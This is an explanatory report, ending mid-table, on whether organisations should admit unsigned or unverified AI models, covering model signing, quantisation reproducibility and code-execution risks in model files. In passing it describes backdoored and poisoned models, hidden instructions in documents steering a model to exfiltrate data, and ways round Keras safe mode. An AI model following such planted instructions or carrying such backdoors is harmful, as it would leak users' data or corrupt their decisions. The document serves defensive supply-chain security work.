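# Setting risk tolerance for unsigned and unverified AI models: zero tolerance or compensating controls

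## What do risk tolerance, zero tolerance and compensating control mean?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence do not train their own models. Many download them from public hubs, websites where anyone can publish a trained model. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from the American research organisation MITRE, says that training a large language model is so expensive that most organisations will run somebody else's, "with little or no method of determining the risks". An organisation in that position can refuse every model it cannot check, which is usually called zero tolerance, or run some of them under extra safeguards, which security staff call compensating controls.

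The claims team at an imaginary insurance company reads several thousand letters a week, many with medical details, and wants a language model to summarise them. An engineer finds a good candidate on a public hub. It is based on an open-weight model, whose developer published the trained numbers for anyone to download. Someone using a pseudonymous account with four earlier uploads has since fine-tuned it (trained it further) on insurance documents. The team proposes to run the model on a company server that can read the claims database.

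The engineer looks for evidence of where the model came from. The hub shows a hash for each file, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if one bit changes. There is no signature, which would be cryptographic proof that a named identity vouched for exactly these files. Provenance is the record of where a model came from and how people made and changed it. The only provenance on the page is the name of the base model and a line about "insurance text".

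### What the download contains

The engineer has downloaded a folder of files, known as a model artifact. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers that training produced. A configuration file gives the model's dimensions, such as how many layers it has. Tokenizer files hold the rules for cutting text into the units the model processes. A template specifies how to join the system's instructions and the user's message into one string. Some folders also include Python code, which the loading library needs if the model has an unusual design.

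That Python code is software, and it runs with the permissions of whoever loads the model. Weights files can act as software too, depending on their format. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, which may include calls to functions on the machine, so opening the file to read the numbers also runs those instructions. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the numbers and a short description of them, with nothing to execute. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an open project on AI security, lists safetensors with GGUF and ONNX among the specialised formats for storing weights. Templates are less obviously software, but developers write them in a small template language, and a program evaluates them each time a user sends a message.

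Kressel and colleagues define an AI model as a software program with its algorithms. That definition is too coarse for deciding whether to let a model in, because one file in the model's folder may be pure data while another is a program.

### The three harms

Remote code execution means that an attacker's instructions run on the victim's machine. At the insurer, this could happen as the server loads the model files, before the model summarises any letters. The attacker would then have the loading program's permissions, including read access to the claims database. Good performance doesn't show that a weights file is safe, because the file can contain both malicious code and an excellent model.

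Data exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of an organisation. Malicious code can cause it, but so can hidden instructions. The Coalition for Secure AI describes instructions hidden in reference documents or images that direct a model to extract sensitive information and pass it on. A claimant's letter could contain such instructions. Model weights can also leak data. Kressel and colleagues reason that a locally run model cannot later leak the sensitive text it processes if it does not change while processing it. A model that does change must be treated as sensitive, because a skilled questioner may be able to extract the text from it. If the insurer trained the model further on its own letters, it would have to guard the new weights as closely as the letters.

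A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can plant one by fine-tuning an existing model on poisoned examples, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that such manipulations often escape detection. In the insurer's case, an odd phrase in a letter might trigger the model to leave signs of fraud out of its summary. The backdoor is in the values of the weights, so converting them to safetensors would not remove it. OWASP's *General controls*, part of a public guide to AI security, advises treating a model's output as untrusted whenever the model or its training data is untrusted.

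### Appetite, tolerance and residual risk

Risk managers have several terms for how much risk a company will accept, and they use them inconsistently. *How much risk is too much risk?*, from the Project Management Institute, says that no one seems able to define the differences between risk appetite, risk tolerance, risk threshold and many related terms.

"Risk" has more than one definition. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the guideline better known as ISO 31000, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The final draft of a newer ISO vocabulary, ISO's *Risk management* (2021), adds that uncertainty is a deficiency of information and the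 root source of risk. Under that definition, the missing provenance adds to the insurer's risk even if the files turn out to be clean, because the company has to decide with less information.

The eight terms that ISO 31000 defines do not include risk appetite, risk tolerance or residual risk. Its guidance is only that leaders should decide the amount and type of risk that "may or may not be taken". The ISO definitions that people still quote come from an older vocabulary, ISO Guide 73, *Risk management* (2009), which New Zealand's standards catalogue now marks as withdrawn. NIST still cited it in December 2025.

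Risk appetite is the broad term. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a NIST guide, defines it as the types and amount of risk that an organisation will accept, on a broad level, in its pursuit of value. The definition comes from COSO, a body that publishes frameworks for internal control and risk management. Guide 73, as quoted by the software vendor ZenGRC, defines it as risk that an organisation is willing "to pursue or retain", though the difference matters little.

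Quinn and colleagues follow Guide 73 and define risk tolerance as readiness to bear the risk that remains after the organisation has responded. NIST adapts the same source for its AI framework but omits the reference to remaining risk, so a reader could apply the term to risk before any safeguard is in place. A companion guide by Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, uses the US Office of Management and Budget's definition, "the acceptable level of variance in performance relative to the achievement of objectives". Unlike readiness, which is an attitude, variance can be measured. Somebody deciding about a downloaded file needs a threshold to check it against, so risk tolerance is most useful when defined as the specific limit of acceptable risk for one category of harm or one activity.

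The companion guide pairs invented examples of risk appetite statements with tolerance statements. A retailer whose appetite statement asks for minimal disruption to its websites tolerates outages of up to 4 hours for no more than 5% of customers. In an example closer to the insurer's problem, a university's leaders accept that students lose laptops but have no appetite for the loss of sensitive data. Their tolerance statement allows up to 10% of the laptops to go missing, but only if the university prohibits storing sensitive information on them. Staff can enforce that storage rule before any laptop is lost. The insurer could similarly protect medical data by allowing models from unknown sources to run only on machines that cannot read medical files.

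NIST does not prescribe a level of risk tolerance for AI. It treats risk tolerance as specific to the application, subject to law, and likely to change as AI systems and norms change.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. The sources agree more closely on this definition, though the glossary by Quinn and colleagues also uses a distinction from COSO. Inherent risk is the risk before management acts, target residual risk is the amount management would prefer to carry, and actual residual risk is what remains after management has acted. For the insurer, the inherent risk is the risk of running the folder as downloaded, next to the claims database. Whoever approves the model has to compare the actual residual risk with the risk the company said it would bear.

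In the companion guide, Quinn and colleagues describe what staff can do if the exposure is too high. Staff can reduce the risk with controls, share it with an outside party, for example through insurance, or renegotiate the tolerance with their managers. If none of these works, they must avoid the risk, which may mean redesigning the system. Quinn and colleagues expect such cases to be rare. Refusing a model is a form of avoidance, so a company that refuses every unsigned model is using the guide's last resort as its default. That may still be right for some harms, but the company needs to justify it.

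### Compensating controls

ISO defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and notes that controls do not always have the effect people intend or assume. A compensating control is a safeguard that an organisation uses in place of a required one it cannot put in place, and it is meant to give comparable protection. The term applies only where there is a requirement, so if the insurer had no rule about signatures, isolating the model would be a sensible precaution rather than a compensating control.

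Suppose the insurer does have a rule that every model must carry its producer's signature, and the pseudonymous uploader has supplied none. The claims team proposes other measures instead: convert the weights to safetensors, delete the Python code, record the hashes of the files it has reviewed, and run the model on a machine with no outbound network connection and no access to the full database. Conversion and deletion address the risk of code execution, and the network restriction addresses exfiltration. The hashes let staff detect a swap after the review, but they don't show what the uploader did beforehand. None of these measures removes a backdoor, so the team might also require a claims handler to read the original letter before approving any large payment, which would limit the harm a doctored summary could do.

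Whether compensating controls give comparable protection depends on the harm, and an approver needs stricter tests than a general impression that the team has been careful. The approval is separate from the controls and is called an exception. It is a recorded, time-limited permission to depart from the rule, on condition that the controls are in place.

### Three meanings of zero tolerance

"Zero tolerance" can mean a target, a refusal rule or a promise to respond. As a target, it means aiming for no incidents, for example no leaks of claimants' files. As a refusal rule, it means rejecting every model that meets a stated condition, such as containing a pickle file. As a promise to respond, it means the company will act on every breach it discovers, perhaps by shutting down the system or disciplining whoever bypassed the rule.

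Only the refusal rule can be applied before deployment. When the claims team submits its model, nobody can tell from the folder whether an incident will happen, and a promise to respond takes effect only after a breach. But a program can check whether the folder contains a pickle file and block the load if it does. Engineers call this kind of automated rule an admission policy.

A target of zero leaks does affect earlier decisions, since a board that wants no leaks will pay for better isolation. But an engineer can't use the target to decide whether to admit a particular model. Read literally, it would rule out every model, because none comes with a guarantee. NIST warns that attempting to eliminate negative risk entirely "can be counterproductive in practice", since some failures will happen anyway and the attempt can waste scarce resources. NIST is objecting to the expectation of zero incidents,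 and an organisation can still set firm limits. In the same chapter, NIST calls for development and deployment to stop where a system presents unacceptable risk.

Some policies are worded as refusal rules but can't be enforced as written. One example is "zero tolerance for backdoored models", because the people approving models can't observe whether a model has a backdoor. To enforce anything, the insurer would have to replace it with a condition it can observe, such as "refuse any model whose producer we cannot identify". That rule would turn away honest work by unknown people. It would also let in bad work by known producers, so a company can enforce it without exception and still carry risk.

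### Unsigned, unverified and malicious

Policies of this kind tend not to distinguish between unsigned, unverified and malicious models. A model is unsigned if it has no signature from its producer. It is unverified if its signature, origin or training history is missing, unchecked or not vouched for by anyone the user trusts. It is malicious if somebody built or altered it to harm the people who run it. The first two terms describe the user's evidence about a model, while "malicious" describes the model itself.

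| Model | Unsigned | Unverified | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student's honest fine-tune, uploaded without a signature | Yes | Yes | No |
| A developer's honest signed release, downloaded by a user who never checked the signature | No | Yes | No |
| A trusted vendor's signed, checked and documented model, with a backdoor that an employee planted before signing | No | No | Yes |
| A pseudonymous, unsigned upload with an attack hidden in its weights file | Yes | Yes | Yes |

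Every unsigned model is also unverified, because a missing signature is one of the gaps that make a model unverified. The gap is not always serious. If the insurer's own data scientists had trained the model but never signed it, the company could learn most of the model's history by asking them.

A dishonest employee is a realistic worry. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of an insider who exploits badly configured storage permissions to alter a model's weights, compromising many downstream applications without anyone noticing. If the insider alters the weights before the vendor signs the model, the signature covers the altered files.

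The claims team's candidate model is unsigned and unverified, and nobody at the company knows whether it is malicious. As NIST points out, an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

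## What does a model signature prove?

Suppose the pseudonymous uploader hears about the insurer's rule and adds a signature to the model's folder. The insurer can then check that its copy matches the files the uploader signed. A match rules out a swap between the uploader and the insurer. Like the hashes in the claims team's plan, the signature doesn't show what the uploader did to the weights before signing.

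### From a folder of files to a signature

A digital signature depends on two mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a piece of data. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature against the data, and the check fails if either has changed.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for applying this to models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published it in June 2025. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, a single signature covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and other files together. The signing program works in five steps:

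1. It computes a hash for each file, usually with a standard function called SHA-256. It can split a very large file into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, hash each one, and then hash the list of results: H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of every file's path and hash, in a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same text.
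3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has "subjects", which are the files and their hashes, and a "predicate", which holds whatever the signer claims about them.
4. It signs the statement and places both in an envelope, so that the list and its signature travel in one file.
5. It adds the material that a user will need for checking, such as a public key or a certificate. The outer wrapper is called a Sigstore bundle.

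Signing leaves the model's own files unchanged and produces a small file that sits beside them. The software company Red Hat's guide *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why one signature over the whole list is better than a signature on each file. With separate signatures, somebody could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every file would still pass its signature check.

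To check a model, the user's program verifies the signature on the statement, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the hashes in the statement. In Red Hat's demonstration on a small IBM model, the check succeeds on the complete folder and fails with a "signature mismatch" after the user deletes the configuration file.

In Red Hat's example, the user also has to type in the signer's expected email address and the service that confirmed it, because the program can't determine who should have signed the model. "Verification succeeded" therefore means that the files match what that person signed.

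### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

A publisher can create one key pair and use it for years. The publisher gives users the public key either directly or in a certificate, which states who owns the key. An outside authority or the publisher itself can sign the certificate. The publisher must guard the private key for as long as users trust the key pair, because a thief could use it to sign anything in the publisher's name. The *model-signing* package, which implements OMS, also works with keys stored on separate hardware devices, where they are harder to copy.

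Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets developers sign models without storing a private key. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The developer's program creates a key pair for a single signing. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming who they are. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate, typically valid for only 10 minutes, that ties the new public key to that identity. The program then signs the model and sends a record to a public log, after which the private key is no longer needed.

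Sigstore's log only accepts additions, so nobody can quietly remove an entry. It arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which each parent is the hash of its two children, up to a single root hash. To prove that an entry is in the log, Sigstore supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry to the root, and the user recomputes the root from the entry and those hashes. This takes about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. The bundle also records the signing time, so a user can check years later that the certificate was valid at the time.

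The log makes misuse visible but doesn't prevent it. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare it to the public logs of website certificates that followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, which issued such certificates. A publisher that watches the log will see any signature in its name that it did not make. Otherwise, a false signature can go unnoticed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who tries to release a model as if the company had signed it.

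Sigstore also makes the publisher's login account more important, because someone who takes it over could request a new certificate and produce a signature that passes every check.

### Claims and claimants

In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends a "claimant model" for thinking about signatures. The producer is a claimant who makes claims about an AI model in signed attestations. The user decides whether to trust the claimant, then checks the signature, and only then relies on the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the user trusts that claimant less in future.

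CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim. Each ends with the words "as attested by identity A", and each requires the user to accept something without proof.

| Kind of claim | What the claimant states | Example for the insurer | What the insurer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model has this hash | "These files are our second release" | That the files were sound when the claimant signed them |
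| Provenance | A certain process made the model from certain inputs | "We fine-tuned this base model on these letters" | That the account of the process is true and complete |
| General property | The model has a certain property | "It scored 90% on a test of summaries" | That the claimant ran the test properly, and that the test is relevant |

The insurer can check an integrity claim by hashing the files. For the other two kinds of claim, it can check that nobody has altered the claim since the claimant signed it, but the claim may have been false from the start. The claimant doesn't have to be the producer. A testing laboratory could sign its own attestation about the pseudonymous uploader's model, and an insurer that trusted the laboratory could rely on its test results without trusting the uploader.

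CoSAI argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement would have to compromise several systems, such as the ones that build the model and issue the certificates. That is a real obstacle for outsiders, but not for a dishonest producer, which already controls the model and can sign in its own name. CoSAI also goes too far when it describes producers who sign as immune to claims of negligence, because a producer's signature on a harmful model is good evidence that the harmful files came from that producer.

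CoSAI describes three maturity levels for signing, which organisations can adopt in stages. At level 1, "basic artifact integrity", a signature ties the files to their creator without describing their contents. Level 2 adds "signature chaining and lineage", linking a model's signature to those of the models and other components it was built on. Level 3 adds structured attestations about how the model was made and what properties it has, which an organisation can check automatically against its admission policy.

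At level 1, the insurer could tell which account signed its candidate model's files. At level 2, it could trace the model back to the base model's developer. At level 3, it might have a policy of rejecting any model without an attestation naming the training data. When OpenSSF announced OMS in 2025, the format mainly supported level 1, and support for extra annotations was still to come. CoSAI warns that suppliers will be at different levels. If a supplier has reached only level 1, an insurer with a level 3 system can check little beyond the file hashes.

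### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature identifies an account, but that account may belong to a stranger. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's model hub, that automatically signed each model at upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. Under that design, the insurer's pseudonymous uploader would have received a "signed" label.

The label is still useful against impersonation. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports that attackers on Hugging Face, the largest open model hub, made their uploads look as if they came from well-known organisations. If a hub controls who can sign for an organisation, an impostor can't sign under its real name. But the impostor can still sign from an account with a similar name, so users have to check the name as well as the label.

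A signature does not reveal poisoned training data or an insider's change to the weights before signing, because the producer signs the resulting model. Meiklejohn and colleagues accept that a user can learn nothing from signing alone about what a model does or how its developers produced it. They cite an October 2024 report that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with a training process.

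The timing of the signature can narrow this gap. CoSAI advises producers to sign as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model between the two. Neither signature detects tampering during training.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose that developers publish a cryptographic commitment to their training data, a short value that fixes the training set without revealing it. A developer could later prove that a particular item was or was not in the set while keeping the rest secret. This would help in a copyright dispute over a specific document, but less against poisoning, because the user would need to know which items were poisoned. Researchers have also built proofs that a developer carried out training correctly, but as of 2025 none had scaled to large models at a reasonable cost.

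Attackers can steal account credentials as well as signing keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 search that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, each of which could let a stranger act as the account's owner. If a hub signs every upload automatically, someone who uploads with a stolen token will presumably get a valid signature in the victim's name.

A signature also doesn't show that a model behaves well. CoSAI states that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, points to the attack on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020. Malicious code in SolarWinds products went undetected for months, partly because it carried a valid certificate. HiddenLayer, which has a commercial interest in the subject, advises customers to scan models as well as check signatures. CoSAI suggests that a company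 may want to refuse pickle files regardless of who signed them.

Some attacks leave the weights unchanged. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who takes a harmless model, changes the accompanying code and descriptive files, and re-uploads the bundle as though it were the official release. According to the paper, existing defences rarely cover text files such as templates. An OMS manifest can list these files, in which case an altered template would fail a check against the original developer's signature. It would still pass a check against the attacker's signature on the new bundle, which is another reason for the user to decide in advance whose signature to expect.

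Finally, a successful check applies to the files only as they were at that moment. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines this problem in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. Kubernetes can apply an admission policy before a program starts, but many companies download the model after that point, so the policy never covers the model's contents. Checking after the download is better, but other programs with access to the same storage could still change the files. If only the model server restarts, it may reload the stored files without a new check.

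An attacker who controls the storage could also supply an old release that has a known flaw, and the developer's signature on it would still be valid. To prevent this, the insurer would have to record the hash of the release it approved and reject anything else, a practice called pinning. Kliukovkin proposed both pinning and signature checks for KServe, a popular system for running models on Kubernetes, and the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

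### When the running model is not the signed model

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantised copy rather than the files the developer signed. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, perhaps 4 per weight instead of 16, to save memory. This changes the weights files, so their hashes no longer match the developer's manifest, and the check fails whether the copy is harmless or malicious.

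The person who made the quantised copy can sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this signature shows only who made the copy. A dishonest quantiser could add a backdoor and then sign the result. To verify that the copy came from the signed original, someone has to repeat the quantisation and get exactly the same bytes.

Liu and Tsai measured how often published information would allow this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that offered models in GGUF, a format popular for quantised models. Two contained no weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For one file in each, they looked for four things:

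- the source weights
- the calibration data, which are statistics that some quantisation methods use to decide which weights matter most
- the version of the quantising program
- the environment that produced the file, such as the type of processor and the compiler, the tool that turned the program's source code into something the computer could run

None of the 198 repositories recorded enough information. The source weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, or about 75%, and 19 descriptions gave the release of the quantising program. No file or description fully recorded the environment, partly because the GGUF format has no field for it. These missing records don't show how many files have been tampered with.

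The paper then reports an attempt to reproduce eight quantised files, two from each of four repositories belonging to one publisher. Using only the published descriptions, the attempt matched one of the eight. Two pieces of information were missing. One was the publisher's choice of precision for each block of weights, which sometimes differed from the standard recipe named in the description. The header of the published file records those choices.

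The other was a compiler setting that affects rounding. A processor can calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, or in two operations and round twice. The answers occasionally differ slightly, which can change the stored weights. When Liu and Tsai supplied both pieces of information, they matched seven of the eight files exactly on x86 processors, the kind in most servers, and five of the eight on ARM processors. The file that never matched came from an older release of the program.

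An attempt to recreate one publisher's calibration data failed, even with the text the publisher had linked to. None of the 186 sets of values matched the original, and quantising with the recreated data changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A publisher that wants others to check its work therefore has to supply the exact calibration file.

Changing one compiler setting fixed the rounding problem in a separate test. The program then produced identical files on both kinds of processor for all four quantisation types. The change barely affected quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the change and 10.744 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. In September 2026, the change was still waiting for approval in llama.cpp, the program tested.

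Until such files are reproducible, tampering can be mistaken for legitimate differences. Liu and Tsai estimated that an attacker could make about two million small, scattered changes to a model with 1.1 billion quantised weights, all of which statistical tests would have to accept as normal variation. They also tested a targeted attack that changed the weights for a single word by amounts too small for the tests to flag. The attack changed the model's next word on two of three prompts, including one that began "the opposite of hot is", which the altered model answered with "hot".

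Exactly reproducing a quantised model does not prove that it is safe. An attacker can prepare original weights that misbehave only after quantisation, and anyone who repeats the process honestly will reproduce the attack. The trial was small, and nearly all the files came from one publisher and one family of models, so seven out of eight is not an estimate for Hugging Face as a whole.

Converting a model from one format to another breaks the signature for the same reason, though the conversion may be easier to reproduce. Liu and Tsai converted one developer's safetensors files to 16-bit GGUF, and the result matched the published version exactly.

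For a company like the insurer, the most reliable approach is to check the developer's signature on the original model, convert or quantise the model itself, and sign the result with its own key. CoSAI treats a user who does this as a new producer, who should pass on the earlier claims. But this approach isn't enough for the insurer's candidate model. Any signature on the base model would not cover the fine-tuning, and the insurer can't repeat the fine-tuning because the uploader described the data only as "insurance text".

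### How many models carry signatures

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Its paper *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes NVIDIA as the first major model hub to offer such signatures, and shows a catalogue page for Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "signed" badge. Users check catalogue signatures against NVIDIA's certificate, so the badge is evidence that NVIDIA published those files, but it isn't a signature from Meta.

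Other publishers have followed. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced in October that the Canadian developer had signed all its Command models on Hugging Face. Google worked with Kaggle to produce the automatic signing described above, but OpenSSF calls it a prototype and doesn't say how many models have been signed.

The figures for Hugging Face as a whole predate OMS signatures and measure a different kind of signing. The hub lets publishers sign "commits", the individual changes to a repository, with a long-lived key. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Meiklejohn and colleagues, drawing on that work and a 2024 study, put adoption at under 2% of models.

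The hub has since grown to more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), so the old percentages are a poor guide to its present state. No newer count of its signatures appears to be available. The percentages also predate September 2026, when NVIDIA confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, so they can't show whether NVIDIA's signing practice has spread to the hub.

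Mandatory signing and dedicated tools might raise the numbers. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with three registries for conventional software and found that making signatures compulsory increased their quantity, while dedicated tools improved their quality. The main registry for Python had neither. Signing was optional, few publishers did it, and users could not verify a significant share of the signatures that existed. The registry's maintainers removed the feature in 2023.

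Signing protects users only if somebody checks the signatures. Kliukovkin, writing in July 2026, found that real producers had adopted signing, but that companies still had to set up their servers by hand to check signatures when downloading a model. A company could therefore run a signed model from NVIDIA's catalogue without checking the signature.

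## Can code execution from a model file be ruled out?

A company that checks every signature can still load a signed file that runs an attacker's code, because the danger depends on what the files contain and which program opens them. Code can get in through the weights file, Python files that come with the model, the model's configuration or template, or a bug in the program that reads any of these. A company can block pickle files and accompanying Python code completely, but it can't be sure that the programs that read the remaining files have no bugs.

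### How a pickle file runs code

Python has a small interpreter, the Pickle Machine, that follows the instructions in a pickle file to rebuild the saved object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to two kinds of instruction. One imports a Python function by name, and the other calls that function with arguments taken from the file.

When a library saves a legitimate model with pickle, it can record the name of the function that turns the stored weights back into a usable object, and Python must call that function to load the model. But pickle accepts almost any function name, including that of the function that sends commands to the operating system. A file that names this function can run a command during loading, before the user has a model to inspect. Researchers have warned about this since 2011.

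Kellas and colleagues cite malicious pickle files on Hugging Face that collected details of the victim's machine, stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes how attackers can also use the hub's dataset loading scripts, which are Python programs that prepare data stored in unusual formats. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites three months of monitoring that found 91 malicious models and several poisoned dataset scripts.

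The code runs wherever somebody first opens the file, which may not be the server that will use the model. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* gives the example of a company's software build system, where a model's hidden code could replace a library with an insecure version. At the insurer, an engineer who loads the candidate model on a laptop to try it out has already run any code the file contains.

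### Code that the user agrees to trust

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who invents a way to encode each word's position in a text for a model. Existing libraries don't include the method, so the researcher publishes code for it alongside the weights.

If the user switches on an option called `trust_remote_code`, Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads a model's Python files and runs the ones it needs. PyTorch Hub, a catalogue of models for the PyTorch library, has a similar option called `trust_repo`.

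An attacker can exploit this by copying an honest model, adding harmful code and publishing the result as an improved version. Siddiq and colleagues also describe attackers who take over a respected publisher's account or tamper with a copy on a mirror site or in a local cache. A signature check can expose a tampered copy, but not a harmful model the attacker uploaded and signed.

Siddiq and colleagues analysed 612 developer discussions and found widespread confusion about the option. Some developers thought it only let the library read descriptive information, and others confused it with pinning the model's version. A user who switches on the option without pinning a version also agrees to run whatever the publisher uploads next.

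### Configuration files and templates

A configuration file contains text rather than code, but the loading program may use that text to decide which code to run. Digregorio and colleagues studied this in Keras, a library that stores a model's design as a list of named layers in JSON, a plain text format. When Keras loads the file, it looks up each name and creates the matching Python object.

The researchers found that a configuration could name a standard Python function for starting other programs where it would normally name a layer. Keras checked little more than whether the name belonged to a function before running it, even in "safe mode". Keras's developers responded by limiting the lookup to a list of trusted modules, mainly their own. The researchers got around the limit by using Keras's internal functions, one of which switched safe mode off. They also found that Keras silently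 ignored the safe-mode setting for files in an older format.

Skops, a library for sharing models built with the scikit-learn toolkit, had similar problems. It asks users to approve any unfamiliar component before loading, but in two cases it checked some fields and acted on others. Digregorio and colleagues found six such flaws in Keras and Skops, each of which let a model run any code the attacker chose. The developers have since fixed all six. Four of the attacks worked through JSON, so a rule that accepted every JSON-based model as harmless data would have let them through. Google's security team told the researchers that loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code.

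Chat templates create a related risk. Developers usually write them in Jinja, a language that lets a template read the properties of the values it receives. In Python, a chain of properties can lead from an ordinary value to the interpreter's built-in functions, some of which run arbitrary code. One of the Skops attacks followed such a chain.

Jinja has a sandboxed mode that blocks access to these internals. A hostile template may still be able to run code if the program doesn't use that mode or if the mode has bugs. Deleting the template file may not be enough, because a GGUF file can hold a template alongside the weights.

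### What safetensors leaves out

Safetensors removes the risk of embedded code from the weights file because the format contains no instructions. The file starts with the length of its header. The header lists each block of weights by name, with its number type, dimensions and position in the file, and may include descriptive text. The rest of the file is numbers. The loading program only has to copy these numbers into memory, and the header contains no function calls for it to run. Kellas and colleagues note that the format is considered secure after independent audits.

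That protection doesn't extend to the rest of the folder, which may still contain Python code, a configuration file and a template. It may also contain a pickle copy of the weights, which publishers often keep for older software. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file of training settings.

The loading program also needs code for the model's design. If the installed library includes that code, the user only has to trust the library. Otherwise, as Digregorio and colleagues point out, the user has to get the code separately, and if it comes from an unverified source, the risk of code execution returns.

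The program that reads a safetensors file can have bugs too. If the header gives a false length or position and the program fails to check it, the program may read or write the wrong part of memory. Attackers can sometimes use such errors to execute code. A simple format makes these bugs less likely but can't rule them out.

A file's name does not reliably show its format. One Skops function was meant to load ZIP files, but if given anything else, it switched to a pickle-based loader without warning, whatever the file's extension. An admission policy should therefore require inspecting each file's contents, and the loading program should not fall back on another format.

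### When a safe loader has a flaw

PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, normally saves weights as pickle. Its `weights_only` setting selects a restricted loader, which follows pickle instructions but only calls functions on a short approved list. PyTorch has used this loader by default since version 2.6.

A flaw in this loader, made public in April 2025, allowed a model file to run an attacker's code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, even with `weights_only` switched on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. According to the finder's report, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, PyTorch's documentation described the setting as safe. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

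Another flaw in the same loader followed in January 2026. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a specially made file could corrupt memory and potentially run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed this, but many people install PyTorch through an operating system that supplies an older version. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*, the Linux distribution's tracking page for the flaw, still listed its PyTorch 2.6.0 package as vulnerable, though that package included the fix for the 2025 flaw.

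The same file can therefore be harmless in one version of PyTorch and dangerous in another. A hash of the file can't show which version will open it. In *Modelstamp*, Dhekne (2026) proposes a tool that stores the file's hash and the versions of Python and the relevant libraries when somebody saves a model, then compares them with the current ones before each load. The check took 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file and 3.334 seconds for a 1 GiB file. At that speed, a 16 GiB model would take a little under a minute.

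Modelstamp doesn't limit what a file can do once loading starts. As Dhekne acknowledges, a model that was malicious when the tool first recorded it will pass every later check. The tool also reports version changes without classifying them as good or bad, so an upgrade that fixes a flaw can trigger the same warning as a downgrade that brings one back.

Reassuring names can make users less careful. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and showed them two Keras scripts that differed only in the safe-mode setting. Code execution concerned 44 of them when safe mode was off, but only 8 when it was on. The survey was too small to represent the whole field, but the difference is large, and the researchers had already shown that safe mode could fail.

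### How common these files are

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained pickle files, judging by file extensions. Many of these also offered a safetensors version, but 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle. Together, the pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month.

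Custom code is much rarer on the largest hubs. Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories that included it on five hubs and compared the safeguards each hub had documented by October 2025.

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Share | Automatic malware scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | Yes |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | None documented |
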